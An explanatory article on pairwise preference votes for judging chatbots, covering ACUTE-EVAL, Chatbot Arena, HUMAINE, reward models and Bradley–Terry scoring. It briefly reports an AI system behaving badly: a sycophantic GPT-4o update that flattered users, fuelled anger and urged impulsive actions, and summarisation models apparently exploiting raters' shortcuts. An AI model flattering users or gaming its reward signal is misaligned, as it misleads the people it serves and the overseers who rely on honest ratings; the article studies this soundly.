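# Pairwise preference as a measure of dialogue quality, and what it misses about user outcomes

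## What a preference vote records and what it leaves out

Pairwise preference is a method of judging chatbots in which a rater reads two responses to the same message, or two whole conversations, and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie. The rater may be the user who wrote the message, a paid reader or an expert in the subject. Companies and researchers collect these judgements in large numbers and use them to rank chatbots, train them and choose which version to release. Voting is quick, and nobody has to agree beforehand on what a good answer contains. But raters vote before the user has done anything with the answer.

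Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, who promised to host their father's birthday and pulled out a week before. The chatbot offers two replies. In the first, it says that the sister let everybody down and that the woman's anger is fair, and it drafts a message for her to send to the sister. In the second, it is kind but agrees with her less, and asks how the sister saw it. The woman immediately picks the first reply.

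Her vote records approval, meaning that she liked one reply better when she saw both. It doesn't record whether the conversation gave her what she came for. The supportive reply did if she wanted help wording a message, but if she wanted to know how to rescue the birthday, neither reply has answered her yet. The vote also leaves out the downstream outcome, which is what happens over the following days or weeks, such as whether she sends the message and whether the sisters are on good terms next month.

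The agreeable reply may well have been the better one. The sister may have a long record of pulling out that a blunt message would end, or the woman might have taken the question about her sister's point of view as a lecture. Somebody would have to check on the sisters a month later to find out.

Researchers distinguished users' approval of a dialogue from its result long before today's chatbots. In 1997, *PARADISE*, a framework by Walker, Litman and colleagues for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, used the example of a caller who wants an evening train from Turin to Milan. The call succeeds if four items (the two cities, the time of day and the departure time) match a key that the evaluators wrote beforehand. One system confirms each item in turn and takes 23 utterances; another includes its confirmations in the next question and takes 10. The framework therefore scores task success, what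 it calls dialogue costs (such as the number of utterances) and user satisfaction separately. But Walker and colleagues weighted success and costs by fitting both to users' satisfaction ratings, so users' approval of single conversations determined how much each counted, even where a key existed.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them more. In the study, 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, they saw two plans and picked the one they expected to help more. The software then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they answered correctly and how fast. Their preferences predicted the more helpful plan with less than 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. Helpfulness here meant quick success on a question with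 a known answer and a three-minute limit, so the study measured the immediate result of an exchange but not later outcomes.

Those later outcomes fall into three categories: capability, wellbeing and risk. Capability is what the person can do. Evaluators have to measure it with and without the chatbot, because one can improve while the other declines. The woman may write more tactful messages with the chatbot's help but get worse at handling a difficult phone call without it. Wellbeing covers how she feels and how her life goes, including her relationships. Risk depends on how likely a reply is to lead to harm and how severe that harm would be. For example, the same supportive reply, with its ready-made angry message, might go to someone whose brother is violent. Risk needs its own measurement because such cases may be too rare to noticeably change the average wellbeing of all users.

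### Why open-ended dialogue has no answer key

Votes became the usual measure largely because nobody can list the correct replies for most conversations. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) distinguishes goal-oriented dialogue, where an evaluator can check whether the system took the right actions, from open-ended chat, which has no precise goal to check. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one speaker suggests going to see a film. The reference reply, written by a human, turns the idea down and asks for something active. A model replies that it would love to, and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but they share no words, so BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts overlapping word sequences, gives the model's reply a score of zero.

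Liu and colleagues checked several automatic measures against human scores. On Twitter conversations, the best rank correlation was about 0.36. On technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When they randomly split the human judges into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so the judges were responding consistently to something the automatic measures missed.

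Later measures used language models instead of a reference reply to assess whether a response suits its context. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) described these measures as an improvement that still did not correlate strongly with human judgement. Evaluators have since begun using large language models as judges, usually to approximate human preference at lower cost. A judge that did this perfectly would reproduce the woman's vote, with no more information about her sister than she had.

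Open-ended requests also make up much of what people ask for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were for writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that suit an answer key.

Scores out of ten are hard to compare because raters differ in how harsh they are and in how much of the scale they use. Li and colleagues add that the systems a rater sees first set the standard for the rest, so scores from different studies are not comparable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran *Chatbot Arena*, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one. They could not hold many thousands of strangers to one grading rubric, and choosing the better of two responses is less demanding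 than scoring each one.

Comparing two answers is also easier than writing a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. Their raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Raters could judge the backflip because the clip showed the result they wanted. A rater comparing advice about a sister sees only the text, not the result the advice is meant to bring about.

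Some evidence suggests that raters struggle to anticipate even the next few turns of a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a check in which two annotators judged 160 pairs of responses from each of two kinds of dialogue, emotional support and persuasion to give to charity. A search procedure had already ranked the responses by how the conversation might develop. When the annotators departed from that ranking, they often called a tie. The paper attributes this to their being unable to anticipate the rest of the conversation. That explanation is a conjecture from a small check, and the procedure's ranking may have been wrong.

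A vote also doesn't record the reasons for the choice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that a vote on medical answers combines several criteria into one judgment, so a response can win on clarity or confidence despite being less accurate. Asking a narrower question helps only partly. *ACUTE-EVAL* used questions about which speaker was more engaging, interesting, knowledgeable or human, which are all qualities of the speaker rather than effects on the listener.

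### How developers use the votes

Preference votes serve three purposes. They rank systems when combined across many raters, as on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard. They provide the data for reward models, which learn to predict which response people would prefer and are then used to train chatbots. They also help developers decide which version of a model to release. LMArena, Chatbot Arena's successor, lets developers enter unreleased models under codenames to help them choose which to make public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests on a small share of ChatGPT's users that track side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and patterns of use.

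Training on human feedback goes in stages, and the work of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI is the standard illustration. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of many prompts. Every ranking breaks down into pairs: four responses give six pairs, nine give 36. From the pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*. Only differences between these numbers carry meaning:

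P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the model that had learned by imitation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the chatbot directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning, but the method still relies on human judgements of text.

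The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The training improved more than approval. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

However, the calculation does not include what happens to users. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors did not write the prompts and might misjudge what the people who wrote them wanted. For a while they also asked the contractors to mark potentially harmful responses, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. The decision was reasonable, and it shows how little raters can report about consequences from the text alone. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),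 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 comparisons. Their raters scored the summaries very highly, but the team suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that the raters relied on.

One rule of thumb, favouring replies that agree with the user, matters particularly for the quarrel. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts or their own interests warrant. In April 2025 OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

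OpenAI had trained that update with a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Those are approval ratings, and OpenAI does not report the results of the side-by-side votes separately, so the episode is only indirect evidence about pairwise preference. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. That diagnosis applies to both approval ratings and pairwise votes. Experiments are needed to test whether sycophantic advice harms people's relationships.

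### Preference and benefit as separate quantities

Most experiments that can settle such a question are randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can count as an effect of the condition. For example, researchers could take a group of people with family quarrels, give half of them a chatbot that takes their side and the other half a chatbot that asks about the relative, and question everyone a month later. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If scores on a relationship questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and the groups' averages differ by 2 points, the effect size is 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different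 questionnaires.

Assessing the responses in more detail does not replace such a trial. Arena (formerly LMArena) has added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. For many questions, accuracy is probably close to what the user needs. But it is still a property of the text, and the woman's quarrel does not depend on a factual error in either reply.

For two responses A and B, let *p* be the share of raters who prefer A. Let Δ be the average outcome among people who receive A minus the average among people who receive B, on some measure of capability, wellbeing or safety from harm where higher is better. Raters disagree and make mistakes. The contractors who trained OpenAI's reward model, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. More votes from the same population give a better estimate of *p* but not of Δ, which may be positive, zero or negative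 even when *p* is 80%.

A vote can therefore be a valid record of preference and still be a poor measure of benefit. How poor depends on how strongly *p* and Δ are correlated across many pairs of responses. There is no reason to expect the same correlation for advice about a broken spreadsheet, where the user soon finds out whether it worked, as for advice about a quarrel with a sister.

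## Collecting pairwise judgements of conversations

Before anyone votes on the two replies about the sister, the evaluator has to make several decisions, any of which can change which chatbot wins. The rater might see only those two replies, read two complete conversations or talk to both chatbots. The rater might be the woman herself, a stranger paid by the hour or a family therapist. The evaluator also has to word the question, decide whether to allow a tie and hide which chatbot wrote which reply.

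### What raters compare

In the simplest design, raters read a conversation up to some point and choose between two possible next replies. This is fast, and because both replies follow the same conversation, differences in earlier turns cannot explain the result. But it misses faults that build up over several turns. Asking a user how her sister saw their quarrel may seem thoughtful the first time and maddening the fourth, and a rater who sees only one turn will not see the repetition.

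Li and colleagues designed ACUTE-EVAL to catch faults of this kind. People chatted with each model, and the researchers kept the transcripts. A rater then saw two transcripts side by side, one from each model, with the models' lines in colour and the human partners' lines in grey, and chose between the models. A team with a new model can compare it with an older one by reusing the older model's transcripts. The weakness is that the two transcripts may have different human partners, and a lively partner can make a dull chatbot look good even if raters try to ignore the grey text.

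Raters don't weigh all parts of a conversation equally. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had workers mark each reply as they chatted and then rate the chatbot at the end. Marks on later replies tended to predict the final rating better than marks on earlier ones, which suggests the workers remembered the end of the conversation best.

Li and colleagues also tried removing the human partner by having each model talk to itself. These self-chats cost almost nothing to produce, and they put nearly all the systems in the same order as conversations with people did. The exception was a model from Hugging Face, which came fifth of eight when it talked to people (one of the eight "systems" was a human) and last in self-chats, where it quickly broke down. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) later used self-chats as a cheap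 test during development and kept conversations with people for the final stage.

In a live comparison, the rater takes part in the conversation. Smith and colleagues had workers chat with what looked like one partner. After each message, two models each wrote a reply, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. This shows at which turns a model gains or loses votes. One large model did badly on its opening reply, perhaps because it said hello less often than the smaller model it was compared with. However, the resulting conversation mixes replies from both models, so neither model's approach is carried through.

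In HUMAINE, a large study reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the researchers sent each message to two models at once and let each model continue its own conversation. They wanted both models to face the same messages, since a short factual answer and a long tutorial would otherwise lead to different follow-up questions. This makes the test fair but unlike ordinary use. If one chatbot asks the woman how her sister saw the quarrel and the other offers to shorten the message it drafted, she can't properly answer both with the same reply.

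### Who judges

The user knows better than anyone else what she wanted from the conversation, but a flattering reply may sway her judgement. Paid readers have no stake in the conversation, and other researchers can hire similar people to repeat the study. However, paid readers have to guess what the user wanted, and some will click at random to finish sooner. Li and colleagues guarded against random clicking by starting each reader on an easy comparison, between a conversation with a weak chatbot and one between two humans, and discarding the votes of anyone who preferred the chatbot.

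Experts catch more errors than paid crowdworkers. Smith and colleagues note that experts also tend to agree with one another more, and that the two groups can favour the same model by very different margins. But experts are scarce, and evaluators may ask them questions that only users can answer. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), for example, two researchers read 400 pairs of conversations and judged which one would make them more likely to come back if they were the user.

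Chiang and colleagues compared volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena with the choices of experts, in this case Berkeley graduate students. The students re-judged a sample of 160 comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts online. They agreed with the volunteers 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% of the time in one match-up and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to volunteers who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

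A user can also be wrong about how much a chatbot has helped. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces HALIE, a framework that measures the user's own experience separately from an outsider's assessment. In one experiment, 350 people worked on crosswords with help from one of four language models, then rated that model from 1 to 5 rather than choosing between two. On all five puzzles, people rated OpenAI's TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the others. Yet its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and did worse on another. The smaller TextBabbage came second for helpfulness, although its users filled in the fewest correct letters overall. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help.

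In HALIE's summarisation task too, people who had worked with the models judged them differently from annotators who only read the results. HALIE's conversation task had no outside readers, so it can't show whether the same gap exists for dialogue. The crossword result still matters for pairwise preference, because solvers who tried two assistants and voted would probably have chosen the one that felt more helpful, and an evaluator without the finished grids would have had no reason to doubt their choice.

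### What the question asks

An evaluator can ask raters which conversation was better overall or ask about one quality at a time. The overall question lets raters weigh everything they noticed. Narrower questions reveal more about why raters chose one conversation over the other, if raters can judge each quality separately.

The wording of the question affects how often raters agree. Li and colleagues tested 13 phrasings on about 20 raters each, using hand-picked pairs of conversations in which a human had clearly outperformed a weak chatbot. When raters had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 87% made the same choice. When they were asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 70% did. With so few raters, that difference amounts to three or four people. Li and colleagues also point out that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understood the question as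 intended.

In Smith and colleagues' turn-by-turn votes, the results usually differed little whether workers chose the reply they preferred, the more human one or the more interesting one. The researchers could not tell whether the models were similar on all three measures or the workers were answering much the same question each time. The HUMAINE team met a similar problem in a pilot study, where 514 people rated chatbots on 30 scales. Ratings for effectiveness and reasoning were so closely related that the team could not separate them using the data, and it reduced the 30 scales to four broad qualities.

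However, a chatbot can do better on some qualities without doing better on others. In HALIE's conversation task, 189 people talked to chatbots about everyday social situations and marked individual replies. They rated TextDavinci above an older model, Davinci, for making sense, being interesting and seeming human, but were equally inclined to keep talking to both. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was because Davinci's replies were more specific to what people had said. When someone mentioned having a cat, for example, all five of TextDavinci's sampled replies asked for the cat's name. Averaging the ratings for separate qualities would have overestimated how much people preferred talking to TextDavinci.

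### Ties, order and identity

ACUTE-EVAL makes raters choose one side. This picks up weak preferences that raters might not report if they had a tie button, but it also collects guesses from raters who have no preference. Suppose 42 out of 100 raters prefer reply A, 18 prefer reply B and 40 see no difference. With a tie button, A wins 70% of the votes that name a winner. Without one, the 40 undecided raters split roughly evenly and A's share falls to about 62%.

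Allowing ties means raters don't have to guess when they have no preference, but a tie is ambiguous. The rater may think that both replies are excellent, that both are useless or that the difference is too hard to judge. Chatbot Arena therefore has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, asked raters which of two chatbots seemed more human and offered five options, from "certainly A" through a tie to "certainly B". This records how strong a preference is, but it also brings back a problem that comparison should avoid, because one rater may choose "certainly" where another with the same preference would choose "likely".

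Undecided raters are also the most likely to fall back on habit, such as picking whatever is on the left. Randomising which side each model appears on stops that habit from favouring one model. Li and colleagues checked for such a bias by putting the same model on both sides, and the votes split close to 50–50 on all three questions they tested.

Concealing the models' names prevents people from voting for a brand. Chatbot Arena reveals the names only after the vote and filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker, but regular users can still recognise a familiar style. HUMAINE's participants could also see which model was faster, because they watched both answers appear in real time. Speed matters to users, but an evaluator who wants a verdict on the text alone should show the answers only when both are complete.

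### Comparisons against separate ratings

The main argument for pairwise comparison is that harsh and generous raters don't have to share a scale. Scores also drift as the raters change. Smith and colleagues found that their ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online, so they had to test all four models at the same time.

Comparison should also reveal small differences, since the rater sees both conversations at once. The evidence from ACUTE-EVAL is mixed. Li and colleagues compared their votes with ratings from earlier studies and counted the statistically significant differences between systems that each method detected. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, votes detected eight and ratings six. On casual conversations, earlier ratings of how engaging the systems were had found significant differences in five of nine pairs, while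 votes on the same kind of human–chatbot conversation found only three. Votes on self-chats found all nine, but some of these differences were wrong, because self-chats had incorrectly put the Hugging Face model last.

In a more systematic test, Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three close relatives: one allowed to give shorter replies, one with only 90 million parameters and one without the final training on dialogue. They assumed BlenderBot was the best of the four and looked for the method that gave it the highest win rate. To get a win rate from separate ratings, they repeatedly drew one random rating for BlenderBot and one for the other model, and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates when workers judged which chatbot or reply they preferred.

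| What the other model lacked | Vote on each reply | Vote on whole transcripts | Separate mark for each reply | Separate rating of whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Most of the parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Final training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Votes were far more sensitive to the difference in length, probably because a longer reply stands out next to a shorter one. That is an advantage only if the longer replies were better. Side-by-side comparison exaggerates differences that are easy to see, and these may have little to do with what the user needs.

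For the other two differences, rating whole conversations did at least as well as voting on whole transcripts on all three questions the researchers asked. When they asked which chatbot seemed more human, ratings gave BlenderBot a 73% win rate over the version without dialogue training, while votes on transcripts gave it 54%. Voting on each reply did better still, at 93%, perhaps because nonsense is most obvious to somebody in the middle of the conversation. But that figure is partly due to the researchers counting each conversation as a win for whichever model won more turns. Counting the turns individually gives 82%.

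Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance, as the study had only about 70 whole-conversation ratings per model. These ratings also varied more from one batch to the next than results from the other methods did. Even so, *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) found a similar pattern. With 32 conversations for each of four chatbots and 32 comparisons for each pair, ratings detected more differences between the chatbots than votes did for most of the qualities tested.

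A single vote is quick, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Four models make six pairs, and 28 make 378. Smith and colleagues needed about six hours of work to compare one pair of models on one question. Collecting ratings took about four and a half hours per model and covered all three questions, although it produced fewer judgements. Large leaderboards avoid testing every pair thoroughly by using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one strength score and estimates the missing comparisons from those scores.

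Pairwise votes make most sense when raters are numerous and hard to train, or when the evaluator only needs to choose between two versions. When there are a few systems and the same raters judge all of them, separate ratings can work as well. Unlike a forced choice, they also show whether both systems are bad.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena applies most of these choices on a very large scale. A visitor accepts terms that allow the site to publish the conversation, then types any message. The site picks two models, favouring pairs whose comparison is still uncertain, and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the names after the vote.

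Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Visitors could talk for as long as they liked, but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most voted on the answer to a single message. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that they were assessing helpfulness and not safety.

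The site has become a company and was renamed LMArena, then Arena. It has leaderboards for images and code as well as text, and still offers anonymous comparisons in a mode called Battle. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month, but did not say how many of the conversations ended in a vote.

Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, and it lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its results to improve their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Arena's income from some of the companies it ranks gives outsiders a good reason to want access to the data and the rules for entering models, though it doesn't make the votes wrong.

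### HUMAINE and the question of safety

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to address two weaknesses of votes from volunteers. Nobody knows whom the volunteers represent, and they often vote after a very short exchange. The researchers paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They filled 22 demographic groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census figures. Participants chose their own topics and had to complete at least three turns before voting, and the median conversation had six turns.

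After each conversation, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Prolific sells human data, so it profits if AI developers decide that volunteers' votes are not good enough and pay for representative samples instead. The team has released its dataset, so others can check the analysis.

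Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 under the team's statistical model. That ranking covers models from 2025 and is already dated, but the differences between groups of voters are likely to stay relevant for longer. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But a leaderboard with mostly young voters could plausibly have a different model near the top from one with older voters.

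Older participants also declared more ties, with the rate on the overall question rising from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. Tie rates varied much more by dimension than by age. About 10% of comparisons were tied on the overall winner, but 65% were tied on trust, ethics and safety.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that people may be unable to judge safety from conversations like these. The topics make the second explanation plausible. The team used a language model to classify the conversations, and it labelled 71.5% of them as information seeking. Sport was one of the most common subjects, and it gives either model little opportunity to say anything dangerous. Health was the most common, at about 13%. Bad health advice could do harm, but a participant without medical training might not notice it.

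HUMAINE had a single tie button, which people could press because both models seemed safe, because both seemed unsafe, or because they couldn't tell. A high tie rate is therefore not evidence that the models are safe. The 35% of votes that weren't ties are also hard to interpret, because the dimension combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, and a vote for the more reliable-sounding answer counts the same as a vote for the less dangerous one.

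The contrast also limits what we can learn about safety from overall votes. If 65% of comparisons were ties on trust, ethics and safety and only 10% were ties overall, then in at least 55% people chose an overall winner despite a tie on trust, ethics and safety. A model could win many such votes while being more dangerous in the rare conversations where safety matters.

Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with purpose-written scenarios, such as high-stakes requests for advice. This would give raters something to judge, but they would still need to know the relevant facts. For example, a woman with a violent brother may recognise that sending him an angry message could put her in danger, but a paid rater who sees only her complaint about a birthday party would not know this.

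## Turning votes into scores and rankings

Win rate is enough to compare two chatbots, but it can mislead when there are fifty, because a chatbot that mostly faced weak opponents will have won more often than an equally good one that faced strong opponents. Public leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that adjusts each result for the strength of the opponent.

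### From votes to scores

Bradley–Terry gives each chatbot one strength, *s*, and predicts votes with the same formula as OpenAI's reward model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The difference is that a reward model scores one response to one prompt, while a leaderboard scores a chatbot across all prompts.

Analysts estimate the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possibilities. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for votes on conversations about images. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with one column per chatbot. The chatbot shown first gets +1, the one shown second gets −1 and all the others get 0. A separate column records whether the first one won. The software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

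The strengths come out as small decimals, so leaderboards usually convert them to the scale of Elo ratings in chess:

Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × s ≈ 1000 + 174s

On this scale, a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring chatbot, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. A 100-point gap gives that chatbot a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point gap gives it a 76% chance. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the conversion to this scale "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change any predictions. Adding 500 points to every chatbot's score wouldn't change them either. A score of 1,400 therefore shows only that voters tended to prefer a chatbot to those with lower scores, not that the chatbot is good.

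Chatbot Arena originally used the Elo method as well as the Elo scale. The method raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after every game, so ratings can follow a chess player who improves. This is unnecessary for a chatbot that stays the same between votes. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes at once because it gives better statistical estimates.

### A worked example

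Suppose 100 raters compare chatbots A and B, and 60 prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 60/40, or 1.5, so A scores 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, higher than B on the Elo scale.

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the natural logarithm of its odds of winning is 0.405, with a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/40), or about 0.204. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 70 points on the leaderboard's scale. The gap between their scores could therefore be anything from roughly 1 point to 140. At the bottom of that range A and B are practically equal, and at the top A wins 69% of the time. With 1,000 votes at the same rate, the margin shrinks only to about 22 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

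Now suppose raters also prefer B to C 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but split 50–50 between A and C, no set of three strengths can reproduce the results. With 100 votes on each pair, the mismatch might be due to chance, since one this large would turn up about one time in 50 if the model were correct. With 1,000 votes on each pair, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The best-fitting scores put A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C, which predicts win rates of 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C. A leaderboard based on these scores would understate the first two preferences and show a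 preference for A over C that raters don't have.

Preferences can also be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister gets three replies: one supports her, one plans the party and one asks how her sister saw it. A third of raters rank them in that order. Another third rank the plan first, the question second and the supportive reply last. The rest rank the question first, the supportive reply second and the plan last. Two thirds of raters then prefer support to the plan, two thirds prefer the plan to the question, and two thirds prefer the question to support. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

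Milder versions of this occur in real votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but the results didn't fit a single order from best to worst. Some of the contradictions may be noise, but a clear winner evidently doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking of the other models.

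### What the scores assume

The prediction about A and C relies on each chatbot having one strength that applies against every opponent, and on the votes being comparable. If programmers compare A with B and teenagers with family problems compare B with C, we learn little about A and C by adding the two gaps. This is a practical concern, because HUMAINE's age groups ranked the same models differently. Prompts also change over time, so a chatbot that left the site a year ago earned its score on older prompts.

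The comparisons must also form a connected network. If three chatbots have been compared only with one another, and so have another three, any gap between the two groups' scores would fit the votes equally well. A chatbot that has won every vote causes a related problem, because its best-fitting score is infinite. Analysts often add a small penalty for extreme scores to prevent this.

Chatbot Arena shows some pairs of chatbots more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. They also calculate confidence intervals with a method that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true. These intervals measure how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting score, and they can be very narrow even when a single score describes the chatbot badly.

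Arena uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models have intervals of 1,390 to 1,410, 1,382 to 1,398 and 1,364 to 1,376. The first two could each rank first or second, while the last can only rank third.

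### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

Bradley–Terry is a special case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. In the usual counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the odds of car to red bus stay at 1 to 1 under the axiom, so each of the three gets a third of the trips. In reality, the blue bus would mostly replace trips on the red one.

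Similar replies also cause a problem when voters choose between only two. If the supportive reply to the woman were compared with a copy containing a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would choose the clean version, but the two would do about equally well against the reply that asks about her sister. Giving each reply a single score can't produce both results.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the pairs of models into four kinds: versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They refitted Bradley–Terry with a multiplier on the score gap for each kind of pair. Unrelated pairs had a multiplier of 1, so a higher multiplier meant that votes between related models were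 more one-sided than their scores implied. They repeated the test on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

| Relationship between the models | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

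A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that named a winner, while the rate predicted from their results against other models was 60.3%. The effect was stronger for pairs whose answers had similar wording, which fits the idea that raters judge similar answers on the few details that differ. However, Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out that different kinds of voters were responsible.

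Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard's order. No model moved by more than 8 points or three places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models estimated their win rate to within about 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce that error. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many were collected. A developer should therefore have raters compare the two versions directly.

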